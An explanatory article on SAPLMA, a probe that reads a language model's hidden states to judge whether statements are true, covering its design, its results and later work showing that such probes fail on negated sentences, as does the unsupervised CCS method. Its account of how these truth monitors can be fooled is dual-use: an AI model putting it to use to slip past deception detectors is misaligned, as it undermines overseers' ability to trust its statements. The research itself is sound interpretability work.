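# SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's truthfulness probe, and the doubts about its generalization

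## How SAPLMA works and what Azaria and Mitchell measured

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) is a small neural network that uses the numbers a large language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. Amos Azaria of Ariel University and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) and took its success as evidence for the claim in their title. The dispute that followed has been less about their figures than about how to interpret them. It concerns whether a language model's internal numbers carry information about truth, whether SAPLMA detects that information or something that tends to accompany it, and whether such information would amount to a belief.

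In their April 2023 preprint, Azaria and Mitchell tested one language model, Facebook's OPT-6.7b. The version published in December 2023 in the conference proceedings *Findings of EMNLP* adds a second model, Meta's Llama 2-7b, along with a baseline and a control experiment. The results for OPT are identical in both versions.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks one token, appends it and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities through a series of layers, 32 in both OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 in these two models, called the token's hidden state (or activation) at that layer. Because each layer also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens, the hidden state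 of a sentence's last token can reflect the whole sentence.

Nobody can tell what such a list contains just by looking at it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property of the text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how neural networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly studied linguistic properties such as a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence. They stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden states. To show that the model also uses it, a researcher has to alter the hidden states and see whether the output changes, which Azaria and Mitchell did not do.

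In 2023, language models stated false claims in the same confident tone as true ones, and the available remedies had drawbacks. Researchers could query a model repeatedly and compare the answers, or train it further on human feedback, which risked making it worse at other tasks. A truth probe was attractive because it leaves the model unchanged and takes very little computing power to run.

Looking at the probability that the model itself assigns to a sentence takes even less computation, but it works badly because that probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. In the preprint, Azaria and Mitchell give an example in which OPT assigned "Vaduz is a city in Belgium" a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true version, with Liechtenstein, scored higher, at 2 × 10⁻¹². But "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein", which is also true, scored 3 × 10⁻²⁰, making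 it about 20,000 times less probable than the false sentence about Vaduz.

### Why a model might generate what it could recognise as false

SAPLMA is based on an argument about prediction. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and what comes next in a text depends partly on whether the last statement was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth" a writer will probably add that this is a misconception from the past, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" the text is more likely to move on to other planets. Azaria and Mitchell infer that a model that predicts well must have "some internal notion" of whether a sentence is true, and that a classifier should be able to extract it from the hidden states. The argument makes such a signal plausible but doesn't prove that it exists.

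Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons why a model might generate false statements even if its internal state contains a signal of their truth. The main one is that a model picks each token before it has generated the rest of the sentence. For example, "smallest" is a likely word after "Pluto is the", because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but very few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest". The March 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the phrase with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, since Pluto is one of the two largest known dwarf planets. The same problem occurs when a model starts a sentence about the population of an obscure town and can't produce the correct figure.

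The second reason is that probability can be split among many correct wordings. Suppose eight true completions have a probability of 8% each and a single false one has 12%. The true completions total 64%, yet a procedure that picks the most probable completion picks the false one. Finally, most systems sample from the distribution instead of always taking the most probable token, and some samples lead to falsehoods. In all three cases, the hidden states could reflect that a sentence is false once it is complete, so a probe could detect the falsehood even though the model has already generated it.

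### The True-False dataset

Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly labeled statements on several unrelated topics to train and test a probe. They found no suitable collection, so they made their own, with 6,084 statements on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts.

For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from tables, such as a list of the elements with atomic number, symbol and standard state, or the top 200 companies in a Forbes ranking. They used a fixed template to turn a row of the table into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false sentence, they took the value from another row at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34") and drew again if the two values matched. The scientific facts came from ChatGPT, which they asked first for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. For example, "The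 sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" was paired with a version in which the sky is often clear. According to the published version, two annotators verified these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that at least one annotator questioned. The preprint mentions only manual curation, but it gives the same final count of 612 scientific facts, so they probably dropped the 48 before the preprint.

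This method takes little effort and leaves little doubt about the labels, but it also produces some odd falsehoods, such as a whale with a long snout for digging up termites. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object to such sentences, citing the dataset's flying zebra. They add that the fixed templates allow little variety in wording, that some properties have only a handful of possible values (an element is solid, liquid or gas), and that nobody checked whether the language models had learned the facts. The oddness is the most serious problem for interpreting SAPLMA, because a random swap that makes a sentence false also puts together words that seldom occur together, and a classifier could detect either one.

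### The procedure

For each language model the procedure runs as follows.

1. Feed a statement to the model and record the hidden state of its last token at layer 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32. Azaria and Mitchell tried several layers because the last one mostly serves the choice of the next token, while early layers extract lower-level features of the input.
2. Pass the 4,096 numbers through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and then through a single output unit that yields a number between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as "true".
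3. Train this classifier on the statements from five topics, with the Adam optimizer, a standard method for adjusting weights. Training lasts five epochs, that is, five passes through the data.
4. Test it on the sixth topic, which it has never seen. Repeat with each topic left out in turn, three times with different initial weights, and average.

The method descriptions in the preprint and the published version do not specify which token's activations SAPLMA uses. A remark about future work in the published version implies that it is the last token, and Servedio and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting the original code. The preprint describes "four fully connected layers", while the published version describes three hidden layers. Both descriptions fit the same network if the output unit counts as the fourth layer.

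Written out, with h for the hidden state, the classifier computes

p = σ( w₄ · ReLU( W₃ ReLU( W₂ ReLU( W₁h + b₁ ) + b₂ ) + b₃ ) + b₄ )

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The matrices W and the offsets b are what training adjusts. W₁ alone has 4,096 × 256 = 1,048,576 entries, and the whole network has 1,090,049 adjustable numbers, or about 1.09 million. The training set has at most 5,472 statements, so there are roughly 200 adjustable numbers for each statement. "Small" is true of SAPLMA only by comparison with a language model.

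Leaving out a whole topic is the most important choice in this design. A probe that has learned which cities belong to which countries can't use that knowledge when it is tested on animals. But a detector of mismatched words would still carry over between most topics, because the false statements in five of the six were made the same way. Azaria and Mitchell's claim that the arrangement requires SAPLMA "to extract the LLM’s internal belief" is therefore too strong.

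### Results on topics left out of training

The best probe on OPT-6.7b, at layer 20, averaged 71% accuracy over the six topics, and the best on Llama 2-7b, at layer 16, averaged 83%. Half of the statements are true, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the accuracy of these two probes on each topic, in per cent, next to that of the strongest baseline.

| Topic | Statements | SAPLMA on OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | SAPLMA on Llama 2-7b, layer 16 | "It is true that" (OPT-6.7b) |
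|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81.3 | 92.2 | 52.3 |
| Inventions | 876 | 72.7 | 89.4 | 50.7 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 56.9 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 60.6 | 77.7 | 48.5 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81.2 | 86.6 | 68.8 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68.2 | 82.5 | 58.4 |
| Average | | 71.0 | 83.0 | 55.9 |

Average accuracy depends considerably on the layer. On Llama it falls steadily from 83% at layer 16 to 71% at the last layer. On OPT it rises from 65% at layer 16 to its peak at layer 20, then falls to 64%. Azaria and Mitchell identified the best layers from the same test scores they report, which slightly inflates the headline figures.

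Accuracy varies widely between topics, and OPT's probe does little better than guessing on animals and elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture, but did not test, that the models' training data contained plenty about cities and companies and much less about most elements and animals. If they are right, a low score may mean that the model lacks the fact, in which case no probe could do better. The false statements about scientific facts were not made by swapping table rows. A probe trained only on the five table-based topics still labelled 68% of the scientific-fact statements correctly on OPT and 82.5% on Llama, so SAPLMA has learned something more general than a pattern created by swapping rows.

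Azaria and Mitchell compared SAPLMA with other ways of judging whether a statement is true. They trained an identical classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it scored 54%. This is a useful check on the dataset, because a crude verbal giveaway in the false sentences would probably have shown up in BERT's representations too. Azaria and Mitchell also prompted OPT with three or five labelled examples followed by the statement, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. This scored 54% with either number of examples. The remaining baseline, which appears only in the published version, puts "It is true that" and then "It is false that" before the statement and compares how probable the statement's own words are after each opening. It scored 56%. They did not run CCS (Contrast-Consistent Search), a method for training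 a probe without truth labels, which they considered unsuitable for text that a model is generating.

All the prompting baselines used OPT, which answered direct questions about truth poorly (without examples, its accuracy never exceeded 52%). There is no corresponding figure for Llama 2. The comparison therefore shows that OPT's hidden states contain more information about truth than its answers do, but not how large the gap would be for a model that follows instructions well.

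### The shuffled-label control

SAPLMA's classifier has over a million parameters and was trained on about five thousand statements, so it might have memorised its training set. The published version of the paper includes a control for this. On layer 20 of OPT, SAPLMA's accuracy on its own training data was 86.4%. When Azaria and Mitchell randomly permuted the true and false labels and trained it again, its accuracy on the training data was 62.5%. They concluded that the classifier cannot completely overfit the data and "must exploit structure and patterns" in it.

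SAPLMA's 62.5% accuracy on random labels does not show that it lacks the capacity to memorise them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on randomly labelled images, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. One of these networks, with a single hidden layer and about 1.2 million parameters, reached 99% training accuracy. They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d numbers each. For SAPLMA's data that would be about 15,000 parameters, although in a network of a different and much wider shape. In the training run that they plot, the image network began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data. SAPLMA had five passes, and its 62.5% is how far memorisation had got when training stopped, already well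 above the 50% of a classifier that memorises nothing.

The control shows that memorisation alone cannot account for 86.4% at this length of training. The test on unseen topics had already shown this more directly, because memorised labels for companies are no help with animals. Neither result rules out that the probe relies on something that correlates with truth in this dataset, such as whether the words commonly occur together. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with that feature as well as with truth, so a probe that relied entirely on it would also do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones.

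Hewitt and Liang (2019) used an earlier, more demanding control in their research on grammar, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and measured how well a probe could reproduce these labels on new sentences. They called the gap between this score and the score on the real task the probe's selectivity. In their test on parts of speech, a linear probe, which has no hidden layers, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added layer helped almost entirely with memorising the random labels. SAPLMA has three hidden layers, and Azaria and Mitchell report no linear probe for comparison, so their results don't show how well the hidden state already separates true statements from false ones and how much the classifier adds.

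### The test on sentences that OPT generated

Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on text that the model itself generates, which a probe must handle to catch the model's own errors. They ran this test only on OPT. They gave OPT a true statement from outside the True-False dataset and let it produce the next sentence, always taking the most probable token. After they removed sentences that made no factual claim, 245 remained. Three people checked these against the web, with 97.8% agreement on average, and found 48.6% of them true. Azaria and Mitchell then trained SAPLMA on all six topics of the dataset and applied it to the generated sentences.

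The best accuracy was 64%, at layer 28, where the AUC was 0.76. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold for labelling a sentence true, which was too low in this test. SAPLMA labelled about 70% of the sentences as true, when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold and tested on the other 70%. The threshold rose from 0.5 to an average of 0.88, and the accuracy rose to 71%. The classifier on BERT's representations reached 51% before this adjustment and 57% after it.

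So there is a signal, but it is a good deal weaker than the headline result suggests. The 71% depends on about 70 labelled sentences of exactly the kind under test, so it is not comparable with the 71% on unseen topics. Repeating it on another model's output would first require people to check a sample of that output. The best layer also changed, and Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good explanation for the shift. Layer 20, which the first experiment favoured, reached 60% here, or 66% with a tuned threshold. With only 245 sentences, sampling error could move an accuracy of 64% by about six points either way. The 83% in the abstract is for Llama 2, which generated none of the test sentences.

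Azaria and Mitchell attribute part of the drop to the sentences themselves, which are more ambiguous than the templates. For instance, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter. Azaria and Mitchell also mention that SAPLMA may classify any sentence that seems plausible as true. Ambiguity cannot explain the whole drop, because GPT-4 agreed with the judges on 84% of the same sentences when the researchers asked it to label them.

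### The proposed use and its limits

Azaria and Mitchell wanted SAPLMA to run alongside a language model and check each statement as it appears. If the probe classifies a statement as false, the system can mark it for the user, or delete it, lower the probability of its words, and generate another. They hoped this would increase people's trust in the models' output, and planned to test this in experiments with human users.

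At the accuracy they measured, such a filter would have let many false sentences through. If SAPLMA calls 70% of OPT's sentences true and is right about 64% of the time, it would pass around 70 of the 126 false sentences and delete nearly 20 true ones. The share of false sentences the user sees would fall from 51% to about 41%. A higher threshold catches more false sentences but also deletes more true ones. Azaria and Mitchell defend this trade-off by arguing that promoting false information is worse than losing a correct sentence.

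Azaria and Mitchell also acknowledge that a verdict of true or false may be less useful than a sign that the model is unsure, which would require a calibrated threshold or a vote among several classifiers. The published version adds that all the tests were in English and that the probe may inherit the language model's biases, for example about ethnic groups. Both versions describe the limitation that matters most for the proposed use. Azaria and Mitchell recorded each sentence on its own, but in a long answer the hidden state at the end of a sentence also reflects the sentences before it, some true and some false. They suggest subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous statement from that of the current one, and training the probe on these differences too, but they did not try it.

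## Tests on negated sentences

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves its topic and nearly all its wording unchanged. Negation is therefore a convenient test of whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. Holding out a topic during training does not test this, because sentences on the new topic can have the same form as the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran the negation test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, two months after the SAPLMA preprint appeared.

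### The rebuild on LLaMA 30b

Levinstein and Herrmann first rebuilt SAPLMA's classifier on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, about five times the size of OPT-6.7b. They trained probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 because they reasoned that a model would determine whether a sentence is true only after its earlier layers had processed grammar and word meaning. They also added Capitals, a dataset of 10,000 statements that Azaria and Mitchell had supplied. It is larger than the other six datasets together and overlaps heavily with Cities. Every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, and they recorded the hidden state of the token before it, after initial tests suggested that the choice of token made little difference.

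For each dataset and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate "instead of the best of three", which they describe as the original procedure. That appears to be wrong. Azaria and Mitchell report the mean of three runs in the published version. The preprint, the only version available in June 2023, has identical OPT results, so those were presumably means too. Keeping the best of ten somewhat inflates the rebuilt probes' scores, so they are not directly comparable with SAPLMA's.

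The rebuilt probes worked on the six original topics, with average accuracy between 77% and 80%, depending on the layer, and 97% on Capitals.

### NegFacts and NegCompanies

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements in Scientific Facts and Companies to make two new test sets, NegFacts and NegCompanies. Negation reversed each statement's truth value, so the true statement "The earth orbits the sun" became the false statement "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements in each new set are true.

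They tested two groups of probes. They trained the first only on the original datasets, leaving out the topic under test. They trained the second on all seven original datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on the other negated set. The probes in the second group that were tested on NegFacts had therefore trained on 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

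| Test set | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Facts | Other original datasets | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| NegFacts | Originals without Scientific Facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| NegFacts | All originals and NegCompanies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Other original datasets | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| NegCompanies | Originals without Companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
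| NegCompanies | All originals and NegFacts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

When the probes are trained without negated sentences, five of the six scores are below 50%. Adding negated sentences to the training data improves every score, but the best is only 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned "some other feature that correlates well with truth on the training sets".

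The result with added training data is weaker evidence than it looks. If the training set included all of Capitals, the probes tested on NegFacts were trained on about 16,600 statements, of which 550, or 3%, were negated. A probe could ignore "not" and still do well on the other 97%, so training did little to discourage this. The experiment shows that adding a small share of negated statements from one topic does not fix the problem, but it doesn't show whether an equal mix of negated and affirmative statements would.

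### What a score below 50% means

On balanced data, a probe that detected nothing useful in negated sentences would score around 50%, as would one that labelled them all false. A badly placed threshold can't explain a score of 37% either, because it can only lower accuracy towards 50%, not below it. At 37%, the probe's predictions are systematically backwards, and reversing them all would give 63% accuracy.

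A probe trained on affirmative sentences can misclassify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." It gives a high score to the combination of the earth, orbiting and the sun. If the negation barely changes the features the probe relies on, the score stays high and the probe classifies the false sentence as true. For the same reason, it would give "The sun doesn't orbit the earth" a low score, although that sentence is true.

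If the probe ignored "not" completely, each right answer would become a wrong one and the 81% at layer 52 would turn into 19%. The actual score of 37.3% is higher, so "not" has some effect. Suppose it changes the probe's verdict on a fraction f of the sentences, whether or not the original verdict was right. Then

0.373 = 0.81 f + 0.19 (1 − f),

which gives f ≈ 0.30. A probe that tracked truth would change its verdict every time, and this one does so about three times in ten. The estimate is rough, because NegFacts contains only some of the original statements. For companies at layer 60 the same calculation gives 0.62, so how far the probe ignores "not" varies a good deal with topic and layer.

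Azaria and Mitchell included two negated sentences in a table of examples, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and SAPLMA labelled both correctly. Both sentences are false, so a probe that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would also get them right. Showing that SAPLMA handles negation would require true negated sentences as well, such as "Humans don't need gold".

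### Training on statements together with their negations

The first substantial reply, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, October 2023), studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using deliberately simple statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". Marks and Tegmark suggested that hidden states might contain both a truth feature and a feature for whether two things are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. The two features agree in affirmative sentences, so a probe can use either, but they conflict in negated ones.

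Llama-2-70B tends to assign higher probabilities to true affirmative statements about cities and to false negated ones. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks France as the most probable country.

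If the probe's errors come from association, training on statements together with their negations should help, because association then no longer predicts the labels. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both affirmative and negated city sentences did better on other datasets than probes trained only on affirmative ones, mostly because they improved on negated statements about translations. Adding "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" also helped, although neither contains "not", so the benefit goes beyond familiarity with the word. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text scored below chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict, so probability alone can't explain the truth probes' results.

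They also intervened on a model's hidden states, which the SAPLMA experiments did not do. They gave the model two Spanish translations labelled true or false, followed by a third for it to label. They added a probe's direction to the hidden states while the model processed a false translation, and subtracted it for a true one. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

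The most effective truth probes used the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean direction. In Llama-2-13B, the direction computed from affirmative sentences about cities scored 0.77 for changing the model's answers from false to true and 0.90 for changing them from true to false. Adding negated sentences to the training data raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.97. These results are evidence that the direction affects the model's answers.

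The intervention isn't evidence that the direction represents only truth. All the translations it used were affirmative, and in affirmative translations truth and probability nearly coincide. The mass-mean direction for likely versus unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in Llama-2-13B, although it classified truth poorly. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the "larger than" ones reduced the effect of turning false into true from 0.71 to 0.26, a drop that Marks and Tegmark didn't explain.

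### A second direction that depends on "not"

It remained unclear whether one truth direction serves all sentences or whether affirmative and negated sentences have their own. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that hidden states contain a general truth direction and another whose meaning reverses under negation. They approximate the hidden state h of a statement as

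h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average hidden state of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P points the same way for affirmative statements but the opposite way for negated ones.

An invented example shows why a probe trained on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions instead of thousands, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). On affirmative sentences, the averages for true and false are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so a mass-mean probe measures along (1, 2), with a positive score meaning "true". On an equal mixture of affirmative and negated sentences, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the probe measures along (1, 0).

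| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Probe trained on affirmative sentences | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative sentences gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong, even though the hidden states contain a direction that classifies all four correctly. It gets the negated sentences wrong because t_P is longer than t_G. If the two vectors were equally long, the probe would give both negated sentences a score of 0, and if t_P were shorter, the probe would label them correctly.

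Bürger and colleagues estimated the two vectors at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, leaving out each topic in turn. Along t_G, the AUC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the two-vector model. They found a similar pair of directions in other Llama models and in Gemma and Mistral models.

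They also built a classifier based on this account. It measures the general truth direction and adjusts separately for whether the sentence is negated. On topics left out of training, it averaged 93.9% accuracy, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same equal mixture of affirmative and negated sentences averaged 94.6%. So for simple sentences on new topics, balanced training data was enough, and the probe didn't need to model the second direction explicitly.

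### More capable models and later layers

Since 2025, researchers have studied when a probe trained only on affirmative sentences transfers to negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight Llama models on six topics. Four kinds of probe, including one with the same kind of architecture as SAPLMA, were trained on affirmative statements and tested on their negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model.

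Bao and colleagues therefore dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They attribute the inconsistency to the language model and argue that simple probes suffice once a model represents truth consistently. In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. They also checked that the direction came from the model and was not an artifact of the probes. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 1.0, but the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 when they replaced the model's weights with random ones.

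However, they count any AUC above 0.5 as success, so "all six topics" means only that the ranking was better than guessing, which is far short of reliable detection. They also probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

How well a probe transfers to negated sentences depends heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative city sentences classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated city sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUCs near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences as more likely to be true than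 true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. If the two are at right angles, t_P is about twice as long as t_G, as in the invented example, and the scores should reverse. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had overtaken t_P, which was fading. On this account, the two directions found at layer 12 reflect a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in Llama-2-13B, where affirmative and negated city sentences separated in opposite directions in early layers and in the same direction in later ones.

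This also complicates the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruction-tuned version at layer 13, close to the point where the two directions balance. Some failures they attribute to limited capability may have come from probing too early a layer.

### What the repairs leave unsolved

Probes' failure on negated sentences now seems avoidable. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences removes most of it, and in some recent models, choosing the right layer removes it even without negated training data. The failure on NegFacts is therefore good evidence against SAPLMA as Azaria and Mitchell trained it, but it does little to show that hidden states lack information about truth.

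The later work doesn't fully explain the original failure, though. Poulis and colleagues found the reversals in early layers, while Levinstein and Herrmann probed only three layers, all near the end of LLaMA 30b. Those layers may have been too late, since SAPLMA's own accuracy falls towards the end of the network. The age of the model and the shortage of negated training data could also explain the failure. Separating these explanations would require rerunning the test on LLaMA 30b at every layer, with balanced training data.

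Adding negated sentences also fixes a known weakness, but Poulis and colleagues found others. They trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which it classified almost perfectly. On similar statements that listed five cities, its AUC was 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information that the first probe missed. Accuracy already dropped at three cities, where a model can no longer judge the statement just by checking whether every listed city is in the country.

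A probe can do worse even when only the wording around a statement changes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction they found was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on both affirmative and negated city sentences once this wording was added.

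## The comparison with CCS and the argument that neither probe isolates truth

Adding negated sentences to the training data fixes one weakness of a supervised probe, but people still have to label each sentence as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without such labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), appeared four months before SAPLMA. It relies on the fact that either a clear-cut statement or its negation is true, but not both. They reasoned that few other features of a hidden state would satisfy this rule, so a probe trained only to satisfy it might find truth.

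### How CCS works

CCS starts from yes-no questions, without their answers.

1. Write each question out twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the hidden state of the last token of each.
3. Normalize the hidden states. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the probe should ignore the last word. So subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
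4. Train a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ · h̃(x) + b), where h̃ is the normalized hidden state, θ a list of weights and b an offset. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

   L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

   L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and take a result above 0.5 as "Yes".

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss discourages that, because it is 0.25 for such a probe and gets close to zero only when one of the two outputs is close to zero.

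Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways and reported the higher number, so a CCS score can't fall below 50%. They note that a conjunction could in principle show which end is which without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group that claim lands in is the false one.

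They tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained much information that CCS missed.

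### Azaria and Mitchell's case against CCS

The two methods differ in what they need and in what has to hold for them to work.

| | SAPLMA | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One for every training sentence | None for training |
| Input | Hidden state of a single statement | Hidden states of both texts in a contrast pair |
| Classifier | Network with three hidden layers | Linear probe |
| Assumption | Whatever separates the labelled sentences also separates new ones | Truth is the feature that training finds among those that satisfy the losses |

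Azaria and Mitchell ruled CCS out partly because it requires turning each statement into a question and running the model on two versions. They also wrote that it needs training data from the topic under test, which is only partly right. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and found that it averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. But they normalized each dataset with its own averages, so they still needed a batch of unlabelled examples from it, which a system checking one sentence in a conversation doesn't have.

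Azaria and Mitchell also argued that CCS improves on direct questioning by only about 4 percentage points, while SAPLMA improves on it by nearly 20. These gains come from different models and datasets. SAPLMA reached 71% with OPT, which scored at most 52% when asked directly, and a baseline so close to guessing leaves a lot of room for improvement. The gain from CCS also varied with the baseline. It was almost 13 points for T5, which scored only 58.8% when asked directly, but for RoBERTa, CCS did 2 points worse than the baseline. Training on labels can also increase the gain. In Burns and colleagues' own experiments, supervised logistic regression beat the adjusted baseline by 16.5 points, although it had the advantage, unlike SAPLMA, of training on the same datasets it was tested on.

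### How CCS can succeed without finding truth

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt CCS on LLaMA 30b, the model they had used to rebuild SAPLMA. Their contrast pairs were plain sentences and their negations, taken from Scientific Facts, Companies and the two negated sets. For one set of probes, they reported low losses but accuracies between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

| Layer | Loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
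|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 56.8% |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 55.2% |

At layers 56 and 60 the probes had mostly learned to detect "not". A simple calculation shows why the losses allow this. Suppose a probe outputs 0.99 for every affirmative sentence and 0.01 for every negated one. Then

L_consistency = [0.99 − (1 − 0.01)]² = 0

L_confidence = min{0.99, 0.01}² = 0.0001.

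The total is 0.0001, the same as for a perfect truth detector with equally confident outputs. But this probe labels every affirmative sentence true, so if half of those sentences are true, it is right half the time. At layer 52 the probes learned a different solution that was no more accurate, and Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify what it was.

Normalization should have prevented this, and for Burns and colleagues' linear probe it largely does. Once both groups average zero, the number that a linear probe feeds into σ averages b for both groups, so it can't be positive for every affirmative sentence and negative for every negated one. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, which lets them use differences that remain after the averages are equal, such as how the hidden states spread out. Levinstein and Herrmann say that accuracy stayed low across the methods they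 tried, so a linear probe might not have found truth either, but their figures don't show that it would have failed by detecting "not".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem extends well beyond negation. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, both losses are exactly zero if the probe outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a probe or whether a linear probe could even express it.

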